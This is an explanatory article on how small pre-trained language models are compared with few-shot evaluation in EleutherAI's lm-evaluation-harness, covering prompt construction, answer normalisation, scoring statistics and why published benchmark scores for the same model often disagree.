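# Few-shot evaluation of small pre-trained language models and the lm-evaluation-harness

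## What is few-shot evaluation, and why is it used to compare small pre-trained models?

Few-shot evaluation tests a language model by giving it a few solved examples of a task, followed by an unsolved one, and checking which answer the model assigns the highest probability. The model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) don't change during the test; the solved examples are only text that comes before the question. Researchers who build small language models, with about a hundred million to a few billion parameters, rely heavily on this method to judge which of two models is better. They usually run it with the lm-evaluation-harness, an open-source program from the research group EleutherAI. The program builds the test text, queries the model and computes the score in the same way for every model.

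### What a base model does with a question

The models under test are usually base models. A base model is a language model trained only to predict the next token, before any training to follow instructions. A token is a word or a piece of a word. For any stretch of text, the model outputs a probability for each token in its vocabulary, namely the probability that this token comes next. The probability of a longer continuation follows by multiplication, or, in logarithms, by addition. If x is the text so far and y is a continuation of m tokens, then

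log P(y | x) = log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

In a hypothetical example, a model asked what plants absorb gives "carbon" a probability of 0.2 and, after "carbon", gives "dioxide" a probability of 0.9. The answer "carbon dioxide" then has a probability of 0.18. Its log-probability, the sum of the two words' log-probabilities, is about −1.71. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf et al., 2024) explains that a single pass through the model gives every term of this sum, so finding the probability of a given text takes little compute.

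A base model has no particular tendency to answer questions. A chatbot answers a bare question because further training has made an answer the likely continuation. A base model is likely to continue with whatever tends to follow such a question in its training text, which could be an answer, a second quiz question or the rest of a forum post. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, explain that solved examples are added because a short prompt alone often leaves the intended task unclear.

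### A complete prompt

The prompt is the whole text that the model receives. A solved example inside it is called a demonstration, or "shot". The complete 2-shot prompt below uses invented questions, but it follows the layout that *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a published standard for such tests, prescribes for school science questions.

```
Question: Which of these objects will a magnet attract?
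Answer: a steel paper clip

Question: What gas do green plants absorb to make sugar?
Answer: carbon dioxide

Question: A puddle disappears on a sunny afternoon. What happened to the water?
Answer:
```

The prompt ends after the last "Answer:". The model doesn't generate any text, and the harness instead compares the log-probabilities it assigns to the candidate answers as continuations of the prompt. The candidates might be "It evaporated", "It froze", "It melted" and "It rusted". There are several ways to compare them, and they don't always give the same result. A question counts as correct if the right candidate ranks highest, and the score is the percentage of questions answered correctly.

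OLMES prompts contain five demonstrations instead of two. Gu and colleagues picked them by hand from each benchmark's training questions, skipping ambiguous ones and balancing the positions of the correct answers.

### Where the method comes from

Before 2020, the standard way to apply a language model to a task was fine-tuning, which means training the model further on labelled examples of that task, typically thousands to hundreds of thousands of them. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, popularized the alternative of putting demonstrations of the task in the prompt. Brown, Mann and colleagues credit the earlier GPT-2 work with a similar use of the prompt. Their own contribution was to vary the number of demonstrations systematically across eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters.

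"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the paper that introduced GPT-3, distinguishes three settings, none of which changes the model's weights. In the zero-shot setting, the prompt contains an instruction in plain language and no demonstrations. The one-shot setting adds a single demonstration. The few-shot setting uses as many demonstrations as fit in the context window, usually 10 to 100 for GPT-3's 2,048 tokens, drawn at random from the task's training set. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the largest GPT-3 model scored 64.3% zero-shot, 68.0% one-shot and 71.2% few-shot.

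The LAMBADA benchmark, which asks for the last word of a passage, shows more clearly what the demonstrations were doing. The passage alone doesn't indicate that exactly one word should follow, so a model spreads probability over words that would continue the sentence. When Brown and colleagues put demonstrations in a fill-in-the-blank layout, GPT-3's accuracy rose from 76.2% to 86.4%, but their smallest model's accuracy fell by almost 20 points. More generally, the gap between zero-shot and few-shot performance tended to widen as models grew, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use the method on small ones.

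Evaluations have since moved to fewer demonstrations, and the number depends on the benchmark as much as on the model. *IronLLM* (2026), which describes a model of 0.6 billion parameters, uses five for the exam questions of MMLU, eight for CommonsenseQA and none for HellaSwag or PIQA. *L20-Edu-135M* (2026), which describes a model of 135 million parameters, uses none. People still call all of this few-shot evaluation, since a zero-shot run in the harness uses the same question layout and scoring, without the demonstrations. Evaluations now often omit the plain-language instruction too. Some recent evidence supports keeping the demonstrations. Qian and colleagues tested 26 models of 2 billion parameters, comparing pairs of test set-ups that differed in one respect. They judged a set-up by whether scores rose steadily with training, were clearly above chance and ranked the models consistently.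 Five demonstrations beat zero in 70% of these comparisons.

### The alternatives

A few-shot score understates what a small model could do after fine-tuning on the task. Brown and colleagues acknowledged that few-shot results were mostly far below those of the best fine-tuned systems. The difference can be large for small models. *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026) finds that models of 360 million to 3 billion parameters, fine-tuned to extract relations between entities from text, rival GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 when those two are given no demonstrations.

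Fine-tuning requires labelled data for every task and a separate training run for each model on each task, so a team with a hundred trial models and eight benchmarks would need eight hundred extra runs. The scores would also depend on how well each run went. A fine-tuned model can also pick up accidental regularities in one dataset, which inflates its score only on that dataset.

Measuring loss on held-out text, which is text that was not in the training data, takes much less work than evaluating models on tasks. It needs no questions or answer options, and every token contributes to the measurement. The loss is the average negative log-probability per token, and its exponential is the perplexity. Perplexities are not comparable between models that split text into tokens differently. The usual solution is to report bits per byte, which is the total loss divided by the length of the text in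 bytes (and by ln 2, to convert to bits). For example, suppose one model has a loss of 2.8 per token at 4 bytes per token, and another has a loss of 3.15 at 4.5 bytes per token. Their perplexities are 16.4 and 23.3, but both need 1.01 bits per byte, so they predict the text equally well.

Loss can be misleading even when it is comparable across models. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), Hugging Face's account of how it trains its small models, gives Wikipedia as an example. Training on it produces a lower loss than training on web pages because the next token is easier to predict, but the model isn't necessarily more capable. The average loss can also hide a gain in mathematics, and task performance can keep improving after the loss levels off. Still, according to the playbook, loss is enough to evaluate many architecture changes. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025)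 found that comparisons were more reliable when benchmark questions were scored with a perplexity-type measure instead of accuracy.

The third alternative is to let the model write its answer and then mark it. This is closest to how people use language models, and it is the only option for commercial models whose owners do not release log-probabilities. Marking is hard because the same answer can be worded in many ways, and the best automatic tools for recognising that two sentences mean the same thing are themselves language models. Biderman and colleagues call this difficulty the Key Problem. In practice, a program searches the output for a fixed pattern, so a model that reasons correctly but ends its answer differently may get no credit. Demonstrations help here too, by showing the model the pattern. For example, the test protocols for base models in *No Second Run* (2026) include eight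 worked solutions for GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, with "The answer is N." as the required ending.

Small base models mostly fail at tasks that require them to generate an answer. Hugging Face regards free-form generation as too difficult to be useful in short training trials, and Gu and colleagues find that generation, mathematics and coding give less useful signals early in training and at small sizes. Choosing among given answers is easier than producing one, so differences between weak models show up sooner. But the easier test doesn't show whether a model would ever have written the answer it ranks first. Biderman and colleagues cite work in which multiple-choice scores based on log-probabilities disagree with those based on generated answers.

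### Why anyone compares small models

Some small models are products. Hugging Face gave its SmolLM3 model 3 billion parameters so that it would fit comfortably on a phone; compressed to about 4 bits per parameter, it occupies 1.84 gigabytes. *IronLLM* is meant for devices that must react in real time, and its developers compare it with other companies' base models of similar size, such as Qwen3-0.6B and MiniCPM5-1B. For a product, the few-shot score is indirect evidence because users normally get a tuned version. The score is useful earlier, for choosing which base model is worth tuning.

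Released models also differ in many ways at once. *L20-Edu-135M* compares its model with public ones by running them all through the same version of the harness. This shows which model scores higher, but the paper warns that it cannot separate the effect of architecture from that of training data or tokenizer.

The other reason for comparing small models is that large ones take too much computing to experiment on. A developer choosing between two collections of training text, or two network designs, trains two small models that differ only in that choice, compares their scores, and builds the large model on the winner. This saves a lot of computing even when the final model is as small as SmolLM3. Training SmolLM3 took 384 H100 processors 24 days and 11.2 trillion tokens, according to Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* announcement. With downtime, the playbook puts the run at 276,480 processor-hours.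 Its standard trial trains a model of 1 billion parameters on 45 billion tokens, which takes eight of the same processors about a day and a half, or some 290 processor-hours, roughly a thousandth as much. Because each trial uses so little computing, developers run many of them. Hugging Face ran more than a hundred for SmolLM3, some on full-size models, and together with debugging they used 161,280 processor-hours, over half as many as the main run.

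For the same reason, researchers use few-shot evaluation to compare model architectures. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) compares ways of arranging a network's layers at 360 million, 1.7 billion and 3 billion parameters, using five fixed demonstrations from OLMES. Such comparisons rely on the better option at small scale also being better at large scale. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained models on 25 text datasets and found that this held for about 80% of dataset pairs.

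### The usual benchmarks

Most comparisons use the same few sets of multiple-choice questions. Each set has a chance level, which is the expected accuracy of uniform random guessing (25% with four options, 50% with two). The table gives Gu and colleagues' figures for the full size of the test or validation set that evaluators normally use. The last column gives their 5-shot scores for Pythia-1B, a base model that EleutherAI released in 2023, as an example of a small model's performance. They computed these scores on a sample of 1,000 questions from each set that has more than 1,500, except MMLU.

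| Benchmark | What it asks for | Questions | Options | Chance level | Pythia-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | the best ending to a story or set of instructions | 10,042 | 4 | 25% | 48.0% |
| ARC-Easy | school science, easier questions | 2,376 | 4* | 25% | 63.4% |
| ARC-Challenge | school science, harder questions | 1,172 | 4* | 25% | 31.4% |
| PIQA | the sensible way to do something with everyday objects | 1,838 | 2 | 50% | 68.9% |
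| WinoGrande | which of two things a gap in a sentence refers to | 1,267 | 2 | 50% | 52.7% |
| BoolQ | yes or no, given a passage | 3,270 | 2 | 50% | 56.8% |
| OpenBookQA | elementary science facts, applied | 500 | 4 | 25% | 40.4% |
| MMLU | exam questions in 57 subjects | 14,042 | 4 | 25% | 31.1% |

*A few ARC questions have three or five options, so the chance level is very slightly off 25%.

The raw percentages are hard to interpret without the chance column. Pythia-1B scores higher on WinoGrande (52.7%) than on HellaSwag (48.0%), but it beats random guessing by less than 3 points on WinoGrande and by 23 points on HellaSwag. Its eight scores average 49.1%, compared with 34.4% for random guessing.

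Most of these question sets are also older than few-shot evaluation. Their creators expected researchers to fine-tune a model on the accompanying training questions. MMLU came with a fixed set of five demonstrations, but the others had no official instructions for prompting a base model. Biderman and colleagues point out that every laboratory has therefore had to work out for itself how to lay out the prompt and score the answers.

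## How does lm-evaluation-harness turn a question into a score?

The harness sets how prompts are laid out and how answers are scored, which laboratories used to work out for themselves. EleutherAI originally aimed only to compare models with the results in the GPT-3 paper. According to the project's description, EleutherAI's *Language Model Evaluation Harness*, the software now includes more than 60 benchmarks with hundreds of subtasks and variants, and hundreds of papers have used it. The current release is version 0.4.13, from 31 August 2026, but the online documentation already covers version 0.5. EleutherAI's *Migration Guide* explains that 0.5 reorganises the scoring code but that existing task files and the main Python function work as before, so the documented settings should hold for both versions.

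One ARC-Easy question, which Gu and colleagues also use as an example, illustrates the whole process: "Earth's core is primarily composed of which of the following materials?" The options are basalt, iron, magma and quartz, and the right answer is iron.

### The task file

Each benchmark in the harness has a task file, a short configuration file with the settings specific to that benchmark. A simplified one for ARC-Easy could look like this:

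```yaml
task: arc_easy_demo
dataset_path: allenai/ai2_arc
dataset_name: ARC-Easy
training_split: train
test_split: test
fewshot_split: train
output_type: multiple_choice
doc_to_text: "Question: {{question}}\nAnswer:"
doc_to_choice: "{{choices.text}}"
doc_to_target: "{{choices.label.index(answerKey)}}"
```

The dataset lines identify the collection that the harness downloads from the Hugging Face Hub, a public repository of models and datasets. Benchmarks usually have separate parts, called splits, for training, validation and testing. The harness evaluates a model on the test split if the task file names one, and otherwise on the validation split, according to EleutherAI's *Your First Task*.

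The last three lines are templates. For each question, the harness replaces the parts in double braces with the matching dataset fields. `doc_to_text` produces the text from "Question:" to "Answer:", `doc_to_choice` produces the list of candidate answers, and `doc_to_target` produces the position of the correct one. Positions start at 0, so iron, the second option, has position 1. The `output_type` line is needed because the default is free generation, according to EleutherAI's *Task Configuration Reference*.

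EleutherAI has an order of preference for choosing a template's wording. If the people who train language models broadly agree on a procedure, the harness adopts it. Otherwise it uses a clear official implementation or, if there is none, a procedure that the people who evaluate models agree on. If several versions are in common use, EleutherAI picks one, preferably from a paper that introduced a model. It discourages comparing scores from different papers, but it expects people to do so anyway and follows common practice to reduce the harm. Task files also have version numbers, which their maintainers are supposed to raise whenever a change would make new scores incompatible with old ones.

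### How demonstrations get into the prompt

By default, the harness uses no demonstrations. The task file or the person running the evaluation can set a different number. But if the task file explicitly sets the number to zero, the harness ignores the user's number and only notes this in the log, so someone who asks for five demonstrations gets a 0-shot score. The code for this is in EleutherAI's *Task Class*.

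The demonstrations should come from questions that are not part of the test. If the task file doesn't name a split for them, the harness takes training questions, or validation questions if there are no training questions. As a last resort, it takes test questions and prints a warning that EleutherAI doesn't recommend this.

The default sampler draws demonstrations from the split at random, and the other built-in sampler, `first_n`, takes the first few in the file. A task author can also write the demonstrations into the task file to use a hand-picked set like the one in OLMES.

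The random sampler draws new demonstrations for every test question, so two questions in the same run normally get different ones. The draws are repeatable because they start from a fixed seed. The default seeds in EleutherAI's *Configuration Files* are 0 for Python's general random-number generator and 1234 for NumPy, PyTorch and the drawing of demonstrations. Two models that run with the defaults therefore get the same demonstrations before the same question. Judging from the code, however, the demonstrations before a given question can change with the number of processors, because each processor starts its own sequence of draws from the same seed and handles only some of the questions.

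The harness then joins the general task description (if the task file has one), the demonstrations and the test question without its answer, in that order. A blank line separates one example from the next, and a single space separates "Answer:" from the answer. In a multiple-choice task, this space is part of the text the model has to predict, so the harness scores " iron" and not "iron". This matters because, as Gu and colleagues point out, most tokenizers treat a letter after a space as a different token from the same letter at the start of a line.

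For chat models, the harness can also wrap the prompt in the markers that their chat format uses around each turn of a conversation. This option is off by default, which is the right setting for a base model.

### What the harness asks the model for

The harness sends the model three types of request. The table is based on EleutherAI's *Concepts & Architecture* and, for the default measures, *Scoring & Metrics*.

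| Request | What the harness sends | What it gets back | Default measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| `loglikelihood` | a context and one continuation | the continuation's log-probability, and whether each of its tokens was the model's top choice | accuracy and length-normalised accuracy, for multiple-choice tasks |
| `loglikelihood_rolling` | a whole text | the log-probability of the whole text | perplexity (per word and per byte) and bits per byte |
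| `generate_until` | a prompt and one or more stop strings | the text that the model writes before it reaches a stop string | none; the task file must name one |

The harness turns a multiple-choice question into one `loglikelihood` request per option. For the question about Earth's core, it sends the same prompt four times, each time with a different answer attached, and gets back four log-probabilities. A full run of HellaSwag takes 40,168 requests.

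For WinoGrande, the harness puts the two candidates for the gap into the context instead of the continuation. In an invented example, it would compare the probability of "was too big" after "The trophy didn't fit in the suitcase because the trophy" with its probability after "The trophy didn't fit in the suitcase because the suitcase". Both requests have the same continuation, so its length can't favour either candidate.

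Some tasks, such as LAMBADA, have only one acceptable continuation and no other options to compare it with. For these, the harness uses the second item in the response and counts the answer as correct only if every token in the continuation was the model's top choice. This is much stricter than ranking four candidates, because each correct token must be more probable than every other token in the vocabulary.

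The harness uses `loglikelihood_rolling` requests to measure loss on held-out text. It adds up log-probabilities over whole documents and divides by the number of words or bytes.

For a generation task, the harness passes the model's text through filters before scoring it. Filters are small programs that search the text for the expected answer pattern. One task can have several filters, such as a strict one and a lenient one, and the harness reports a separate score for each. A task can also combine several responses to the same prompt. Log-likelihood tasks always use one repeat because they don't sample text randomly, so a second response would be the same.

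The request type determines which models a test can evaluate. EleutherAI lists OpenAI's and Anthropic's chat interfaces as supporting only generation, because they don't provide log-probabilities. Small base models with public weights support all three types, because researchers can run them on their own machines with Hugging Face's transformers library or the faster vLLM. Output from vLLM occasionally differs from that of transformers. EleutherAI treats transformers as the reference and provides a script for checking vLLM results against it.

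### Four ways to choose the answer

The model has now returned four log-probabilities, and the harness has to pick one answer. The obvious rule is to take the highest. The trouble is that every additional token multiplies the probability by a number below one, so long answers tend to lose to short ones whatever they say. Researchers have tried several corrections for this. Let q be the prompt, a a candidate answer, and u a neutral context that doesn't contain the question. With natural logarithms, the four common scores are:

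- none: log P(a | q)
- per token: log P(a | q) ÷ number of tokens in a
- per character: log P(a | q) ÷ number of characters in a
- PMI: log P(a | q) − log P(a | u)

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how much the question raises the probability of the answer. Gu and colleagues use the single word "Answer:" as the neutral context.

The next table uses invented numbers to show the results the rules can give for one set of responses to the question about Earth's core.

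| Answer | log P with the question | Characters | Per character | log P without the question | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iron | **−6.0** | 4 | −1.50 | −9.0 | **3.0** |
| basalt | −7.2 | 6 | **−1.20** | −9.5 | 2.3 |
| magma | −8.0 | 5 | −1.60 | −9.4 | 1.4 |
| quartz | −9.0 | 6 | −1.50 | −10.2 | 1.2 |

Without normalisation, the harness picks iron, which has a probability of about 0.25%, compared with 0.07% for basalt. The four options together account for less than 0.4% of the probability, so the model would almost certainly have written something else if it were generating text freely, but the harness only compares the options with each other.

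Dividing by the number of characters gives basalt the higher score, so the model gets the question wrong. The correction is meant for answers that differ a lot in length, but here basalt's two extra letters are enough to outweigh a threefold difference in probability. Gu and colleagues also count the space before the answer as a character, which changes the scores to −1.20 for iron and −1.03 for basalt, so basalt still scores higher.

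"Iron" wins again under PMI. Adding the question makes "iron" about 20 times as likely (e³ ≈ 20) and "basalt" about 10 times as likely. The result depends on how likely each word is without the question. If the log-probability of "iron" without the question had been −8.0 instead of −9.0, its PMI would have been 2.0 and "basalt" would have won.

The result of per-token normalisation depends on the tokenizer. If each of the four words is one token, iron still has the highest score. But if the tokenizer splits "basalt" into two tokens, its score becomes −3.6, well above iron's −6.0. Two models could therefore assign the same probability to every text and still get different scores. According to EleutherAI's *Multiple Choice Normalization*, the harness doesn't report the per-token score because its tasks are supposed to be independent of the tokenizer. The GPT-3 paper used per-token scores for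 most tasks. For ARC, OpenBookQA and RACE it used PMI, and the only reason it gave was that this improved the results.

By default, the harness applies two of the four rules to multiple-choice tasks and prints both results. `acc` is accuracy without normalisation, and `acc_norm` is accuracy with per-character normalisation. The example question would count as correct for `acc` and wrong for `acc_norm`. A task file can also include PMI, under the name `acc_mutual_info`, but this doubles the number of requests because the model also has to score every answer without the question.

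According to EleutherAI's note on normalisation, `acc_norm` divides by the number of bytes, but the code in EleutherAI's *Metrics* divides by the number of characters, and a separate measure, `acc_bytes`, divides by bytes. The two counts are the same for plain English text but can differ when answers contain accented letters or non-Latin scripts, where one character takes two or more bytes.

The length corrections matter only when the model scores the text of the answers. If the prompt lists the options and the model scores the letters A to D, the answers are equally long, so `acc` equals `acc_norm`.

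### Which normalisation gives the best scores?

Gu and colleagues compared all four rules on 15 base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, scoring the text of the answers each time. The table gives the number of models for which each rule produced the highest accuracy. It leaves out WinoGrande, where the continuations are identical and the choice of rule doesn't affect the result. The last two columns give the rule that OLMES adopted and how many percentage points its accuracy falls below what the best rule for each model would have given.

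| Benchmark | None | Per token | Per character | PMI | OLMES rule | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0 | 0 | 15 | 0 | per character | 0.0 |
| ARC-Easy | 1 | 1 | 13 | 0 | per character | 0.1 |
| Social IQA | 1 | 1 | 13 | 0 | per character | 0.1 |
| PIQA | 0 | 7 | 7 | 1 | per character | 0.2 |
| MMLU | 0 | 0 | 7 | 8 | per character | 0.4 |
| BoolQ | 7 | 0 | 7 | 1 | none | 1.1 |
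| CommonsenseQA | 1 | 1 | 5 | 8 | PMI | 0.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0 | 0 | 5 | 10 | PMI | 0.2 |
| OpenBookQA | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 | PMI | 0.0 |

The best rule depends much more on the benchmark than on the model. Per-character scoring was best for all 15 models on HellaSwag and for 13 of the 15 on ARC-Easy. It usually helps on ARC-Easy, though not with the question about Earth's core as set up above.

PMI did best on OpenBookQA, ARC-Challenge and CommonsenseQA. Gu and colleagues attribute this to unusual wording among the answers. A model is less likely to write "Whirlpool bath" than "Bathtub" whatever the question is, and PMI corrects for this by subtracting the answer's log-probability without the question. On MMLU, PMI was best for one more model than per-character scoring, but Gu and colleagues chose per-character scoring because it needs no extra requests.

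Length correction can raise a BoolQ score for a bad reason. The only answers are "yes" and "no", each a single token, so there is no difference in token length to correct. Per-character scoring still did best for seven models, which Gu and colleagues attribute to "yes" having one more letter than "no". Suppose a model gives "no" a log-probability of −0.7 and "yes" −0.9. Dividing by two and three letters gives −0.35 and −0.30, which changes the answer from "no" to "yes". OLMES uses no normalisation here, although this lowers the score by 1.1 points, the largest shortfall in the table.

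That case also shows a weakness in choosing the best rule by accuracy, since a rule can get the highest accuracy by accident. The last column compares the OLMES rule only with the best rule, so its small numbers mean that the recommended rules are good ones, not that any rule will do. Only four of the 15 models have fewer than 2 billion parameters. This hardly matters for HellaSwag and OpenBookQA, where all 15 models agreed, but a developer of small models can't tell from the table which rule to use for PIQA or MMLU.

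Harness users can come close to the OLMES choices by reading `acc` for BoolQ and WinoGrande, `acc_norm` for HellaSwag, ARC-Easy, Social IQA, PIQA and MMLU, and `acc_mutual_info` for the other three tasks. It is important to choose the metrics before looking at the results, because the harness prints two accuracies for most multiple-choice tasks, and reporting the higher one each time makes a model look slightly better than it is.

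### From single answers to a score

Each question now has a 1 or a 0, and the accuracy is the mean of these over all questions. The harness prints a standard error next to it, which reflects only the limited number of questions in the benchmark. For a mean, it is the sample standard deviation of the question scores divided by the square root of the number of questions n. For an accuracy p, this comes to

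standard error = √( p(1 − p) / (n − 1) )

The harness has no formula for the standard error of measures that aren't simple means, such as the F1 score, so it estimates their standard error by bootstrapping. It draws many new sets of questions at random from the original set, with repeats allowed, and measures how much the result varies from set to set. EleutherAI's *Entry Points* gives the default as 100,000 sets.

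Some benchmarks consist of several tasks. MMLU, for example, has a separate accuracy for each subject. The combined score can weight every question equally or every subject equally. In the second case, a subject with few questions counts as much as one with many. Gu and colleagues weight subjects equally, but report that the choice generally makes little difference.

Accuracy ignores the margin by which an answer wins. In the example, iron would count as correct whether it beat basalt by 1.2 or by 0.01. The code in EleutherAI's documentation includes measures that keep this information. One is the bits per byte of the correct answer, a perplexity-type measure of the kind that Heineman and colleagues found more reliable for comparing models. Another is the Brier score, which rescales the options' probabilities to add up to 1 and then sums their squared differences from a perfect answer (1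 for the correct option and 0 for the others). In the example, the rescaled probabilities are 67% for iron, 20% for basalt, 9% for magma and 3% for quartz, which gives a score of 0.16. A perfect answer scores 0, and an even spread over four options scores 0.75.

### What the harness saves

Alongside the scores, the harness records the model's name and settings, the batch size, the four random seeds, the date, details of the computing environment and the tokenizer, and the exact revision of its own code. It also records whether the run was limited to part of the benchmark. The `limit` option takes questions from the beginning of the file, and EleutherAI recommends it only for testing. The 1,000-question samples in OLMES are instead drawn at random with a fixed seed, so they are the same every time. The harness can run such a sample if the user supplies the question numbers.

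The harness can also save a log of every question with the model's responses. The main Python function does this by default, but on the command line the user has to add `--log_samples` and a folder for the output. The log for the question about Earth's core would contain all four log-probabilities, so a researcher could later see that `acc` and `acc_norm` gave different results for it, or apply per-token normalisation without running the model again. Comparing two models question by question also requires these logs, since the averages don't show which questions each model got right.

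The version of the code matters because EleutherAI has corrected errors that affected published numbers. Version 0.4.0 sometimes cut generated answers short because it mishandled stop strings, a fault that EleutherAI fixed in 0.4.1. Versions before 0.4.2 printed standard errors that were much too large for groups of tasks such as MMLU, according to EleutherAI's notes for that release, though the accuracies were unaffected. Version 0.4.6 changed the spacing around answers for models that use a chat format, and EleutherAI listed this as incompatible with earlier results, particularly on multiple-choice tasks. The spacing change doesn't affect base models tested without a chat format, but a tuned model's scores from before and after it can't safely be compared.

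## Why do reports disagree about the same model, and what does a fixed harness repair?

Reported scores for the same model on the same benchmark can differ widely. Gu and colleagues collected published ARC-Challenge results for well-known base models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. Llama3-8B scores 60.2% in one source and 78.6% in another, and Llama2-13B scores 59.4% and 67.6%. The table gives the results for five of the models, along with the scores Gu and colleagues measured under OLMES.

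The sources differ in several ways, including how they present the question. In the cloze form, the prompt contains the question without the options, and the evaluator compares the log-probabilities of the answer texts, such as "iron" and "basalt". In the multiple-choice form, the prompt lists the options under the letters A to D, and the evaluator compares only the log-probabilities of the letters.

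| Source of the score | Shots | Form | Normalisation | Llama2-7B | Llama2-13B | Llama3-8B | Mistral-7B | Falcon-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 25 | cloze | per character | 53.1 | 59.4 | 60.2 | 60.0 | 47.9 |
| Llama 2 paper | 0 | cloze | per character | 45.9 | 49.4 | – | – | 42.4 |
| Mistral 7B paper | 0 | cloze? | ? | 43.2 | 48.8 | – | 55.5 | – |
| Falcon paper | 0 | cloze | per character? | 45.9 | 49.4 | – | 54.9 | 44.5 |
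| OLMo paper | 0 | cloze | PMI | 48.5 | – | – | – | 47.5 |
| Llama 3 model card | 25 | multiple-choice | none | 53.7 | 67.6 | 78.6 | – | – |
| OLMES | 5 | the better of the two | PMI or none | 54.2 | 67.3* | 79.3* | 78.6* | 49.7 |

*Multiple-choice form. A question mark means that the source doesn't document the choice or didn't make the same one for every model.

On these questions, Llama2-13B and Llama3-8B are 0.8 points apart on the leaderboard and 11 points apart on the Llama 3 model card. Comparing scores from different rows can even reverse the order of two models. The Mistral 7B paper reports 55.5% for Mistral-7B and the leaderboard reports 59.4% for Llama2-13B, so Llama2-13B looks better by about 4 points. But every source in the table that tested both models put Mistral-7B ahead.

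Researchers often have to combine scores from different reports. Biderman and colleagues mention Meta's paper on the first LLaMA models, in which Meta copied the scores of PaLM and Chinchilla from those models' technical reports. Neither model was public, so Meta couldn't test them itself.

### Where the gaps come from

The leaderboard and the Llama 3 model card both used 25 demonstrations, so the main documented difference between them is the form of the question. Switching from cloze to multiple-choice adds 18.4 points for Llama3-8B, 8.2 for Llama2-13B and 0.6 for Llama2-7B. Biderman and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison, with one version of the harness, no demonstrations, and task files that differed only in the form of the question. Mistral-7B rose from 50.1% to 72.4% on ARC-Challenge, while Falcon-7B fell from 40.2% to 25.9%, about chance level. Because the size and direction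 of the change depend on the model, no fixed correction could convert one kind of score into the other.

The number of demonstrations also affects scores. The leaderboard and the Llama 2 paper both used the cloze form with per-character scores, but the leaderboard's 25-shot results are 5 to 10 points higher than the paper's 0-shot results. The leaderboard used 25 demonstrations for ARC-Challenge, 10 for HellaSwag and 5 for WinoGrande. Stanford's HELM, another widely used evaluation framework, used none for HellaSwag.

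The Llama 2 and OLMo papers show the effect of normalisation, since both used the cloze form without demonstrations. With PMI instead of per-character scores, Falcon-7B gains 5.1 points and Llama2-7B gains 2.6, which reduces Llama2-7B's lead from 3.5 points to 1.0. The two papers may also have differed in unreported ways, so normalisation may not account for all of this.

The effect of prompt wording is harder to assess. Evaluators write "Question:" or "Q:", and label the options "A." or "(A)". Gu and colleagues cite work in which changing the formatting and demonstrations changed accuracy on a single task by as much as 80%. In their own tests, small wording changes within the OLMES guidelines made little difference. They expect larger effects from unnatural prompts, such as those that label answers with rare symbols, and from randomly drawn demonstrations that happen to be noisy or unbalanced.

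Two evaluators may also have used different questions. One might take the validation split and the other the test split, or one might use only a sample. If a model gets half of HellaSwag's 10,042 questions right, its score on a random 1,000 of them will typically differ from its score on the full set by about 1.5 points.

Some causes are so small that papers rarely mention them:

- Truncation. A prompt that exceeds the model's context window loses some of its text. OLMES limits every model to 2,048 tokens, which affects only a few MMLU questions with five demonstrations, but longer prompts would reach the limit more often.
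- Spacing. Suppose the prompt lists an option as "B." at the start of a line, and the model then has to predict " B" after "Answer:". Because of the space, the model usually has to match two different tokens. OLMES avoids this by putting a space before each listed letter. Some models, such as Google's Gemma, also need a special token at the start of the text.
- Numerical precision. Loading a model with 8-bit numbers to save memory can change its answers. So can the batch size or the type of graphics processor, if two options are almost tied. Gu and colleagues see no easy way around this except to count near-ties as ties.

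Finally, evaluators can disagree about how to combine results. Biderman and colleagues say the correct MMLU score weights every question equally, as the benchmark's official script does, while OLMES weights every subject equally. They put the difference at several points, more than Gu and colleagues found.

Perplexity figures also depend on the unit used. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) gives Llama-2-7B's perplexity on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, as 5.47 per token and 8.79 per word. For Meta's older OPT-6.7B, the figures are 10.86 and 12.29. Each model's two figures come from the same total loss. Llama-2-7B's lead looks much larger per token, partly because its tokenizer splits the text into more pieces, about 1.28 per word compared with 1.05 for OPT-6.7B. The harness reports perplexity per word and per byte, while papers on model compression often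 report it per token.

### The Open LLM Leaderboard dispute of 2023

Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard publicly ranked openly available models using scores that Hugging Face computed with the harness. In 2023, users noticed that Meta's LLaMA models had far lower MMLU scores there than in Meta's own paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* investigated the difference by comparing three programs that all computed an "MMLU score": the benchmark's original code, HELM and the harness.

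The original code, HELM and the harness all used five demonstrations and nearly the same prompt. The harness left out the opening line that names the subject and added "Choices:" before the options. The scoring differed much more. The original code compared the probabilities of the four letters. HELM had the model generate the next token and gave credit only for the right letter, so a model could fail by assigning a higher probability to a word that wasn't an option. The harness compared the probabilities of complete answers, including both the letter and the text after it.

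| Model | Original code | HELM | Harness (January 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| LLaMA-13B | 47.0% | 47.1% | 37.7% |
| LLaMA-7B | 35.1% | 33.9% | 34.2% |
| RedPajama-INCITE-7B | 26.9% | 27.5% | 34.0% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% |

LLaMA-65B scored almost 15 points lower with the harness than with the original code, while the three weakest models scored 7 to 10 points higher. Falcon-40B ranked first with the harness and third with the other two programs. Falcon-7B scored slightly higher than LLaMA-7B with the harness but almost 10 points lower with the original code.

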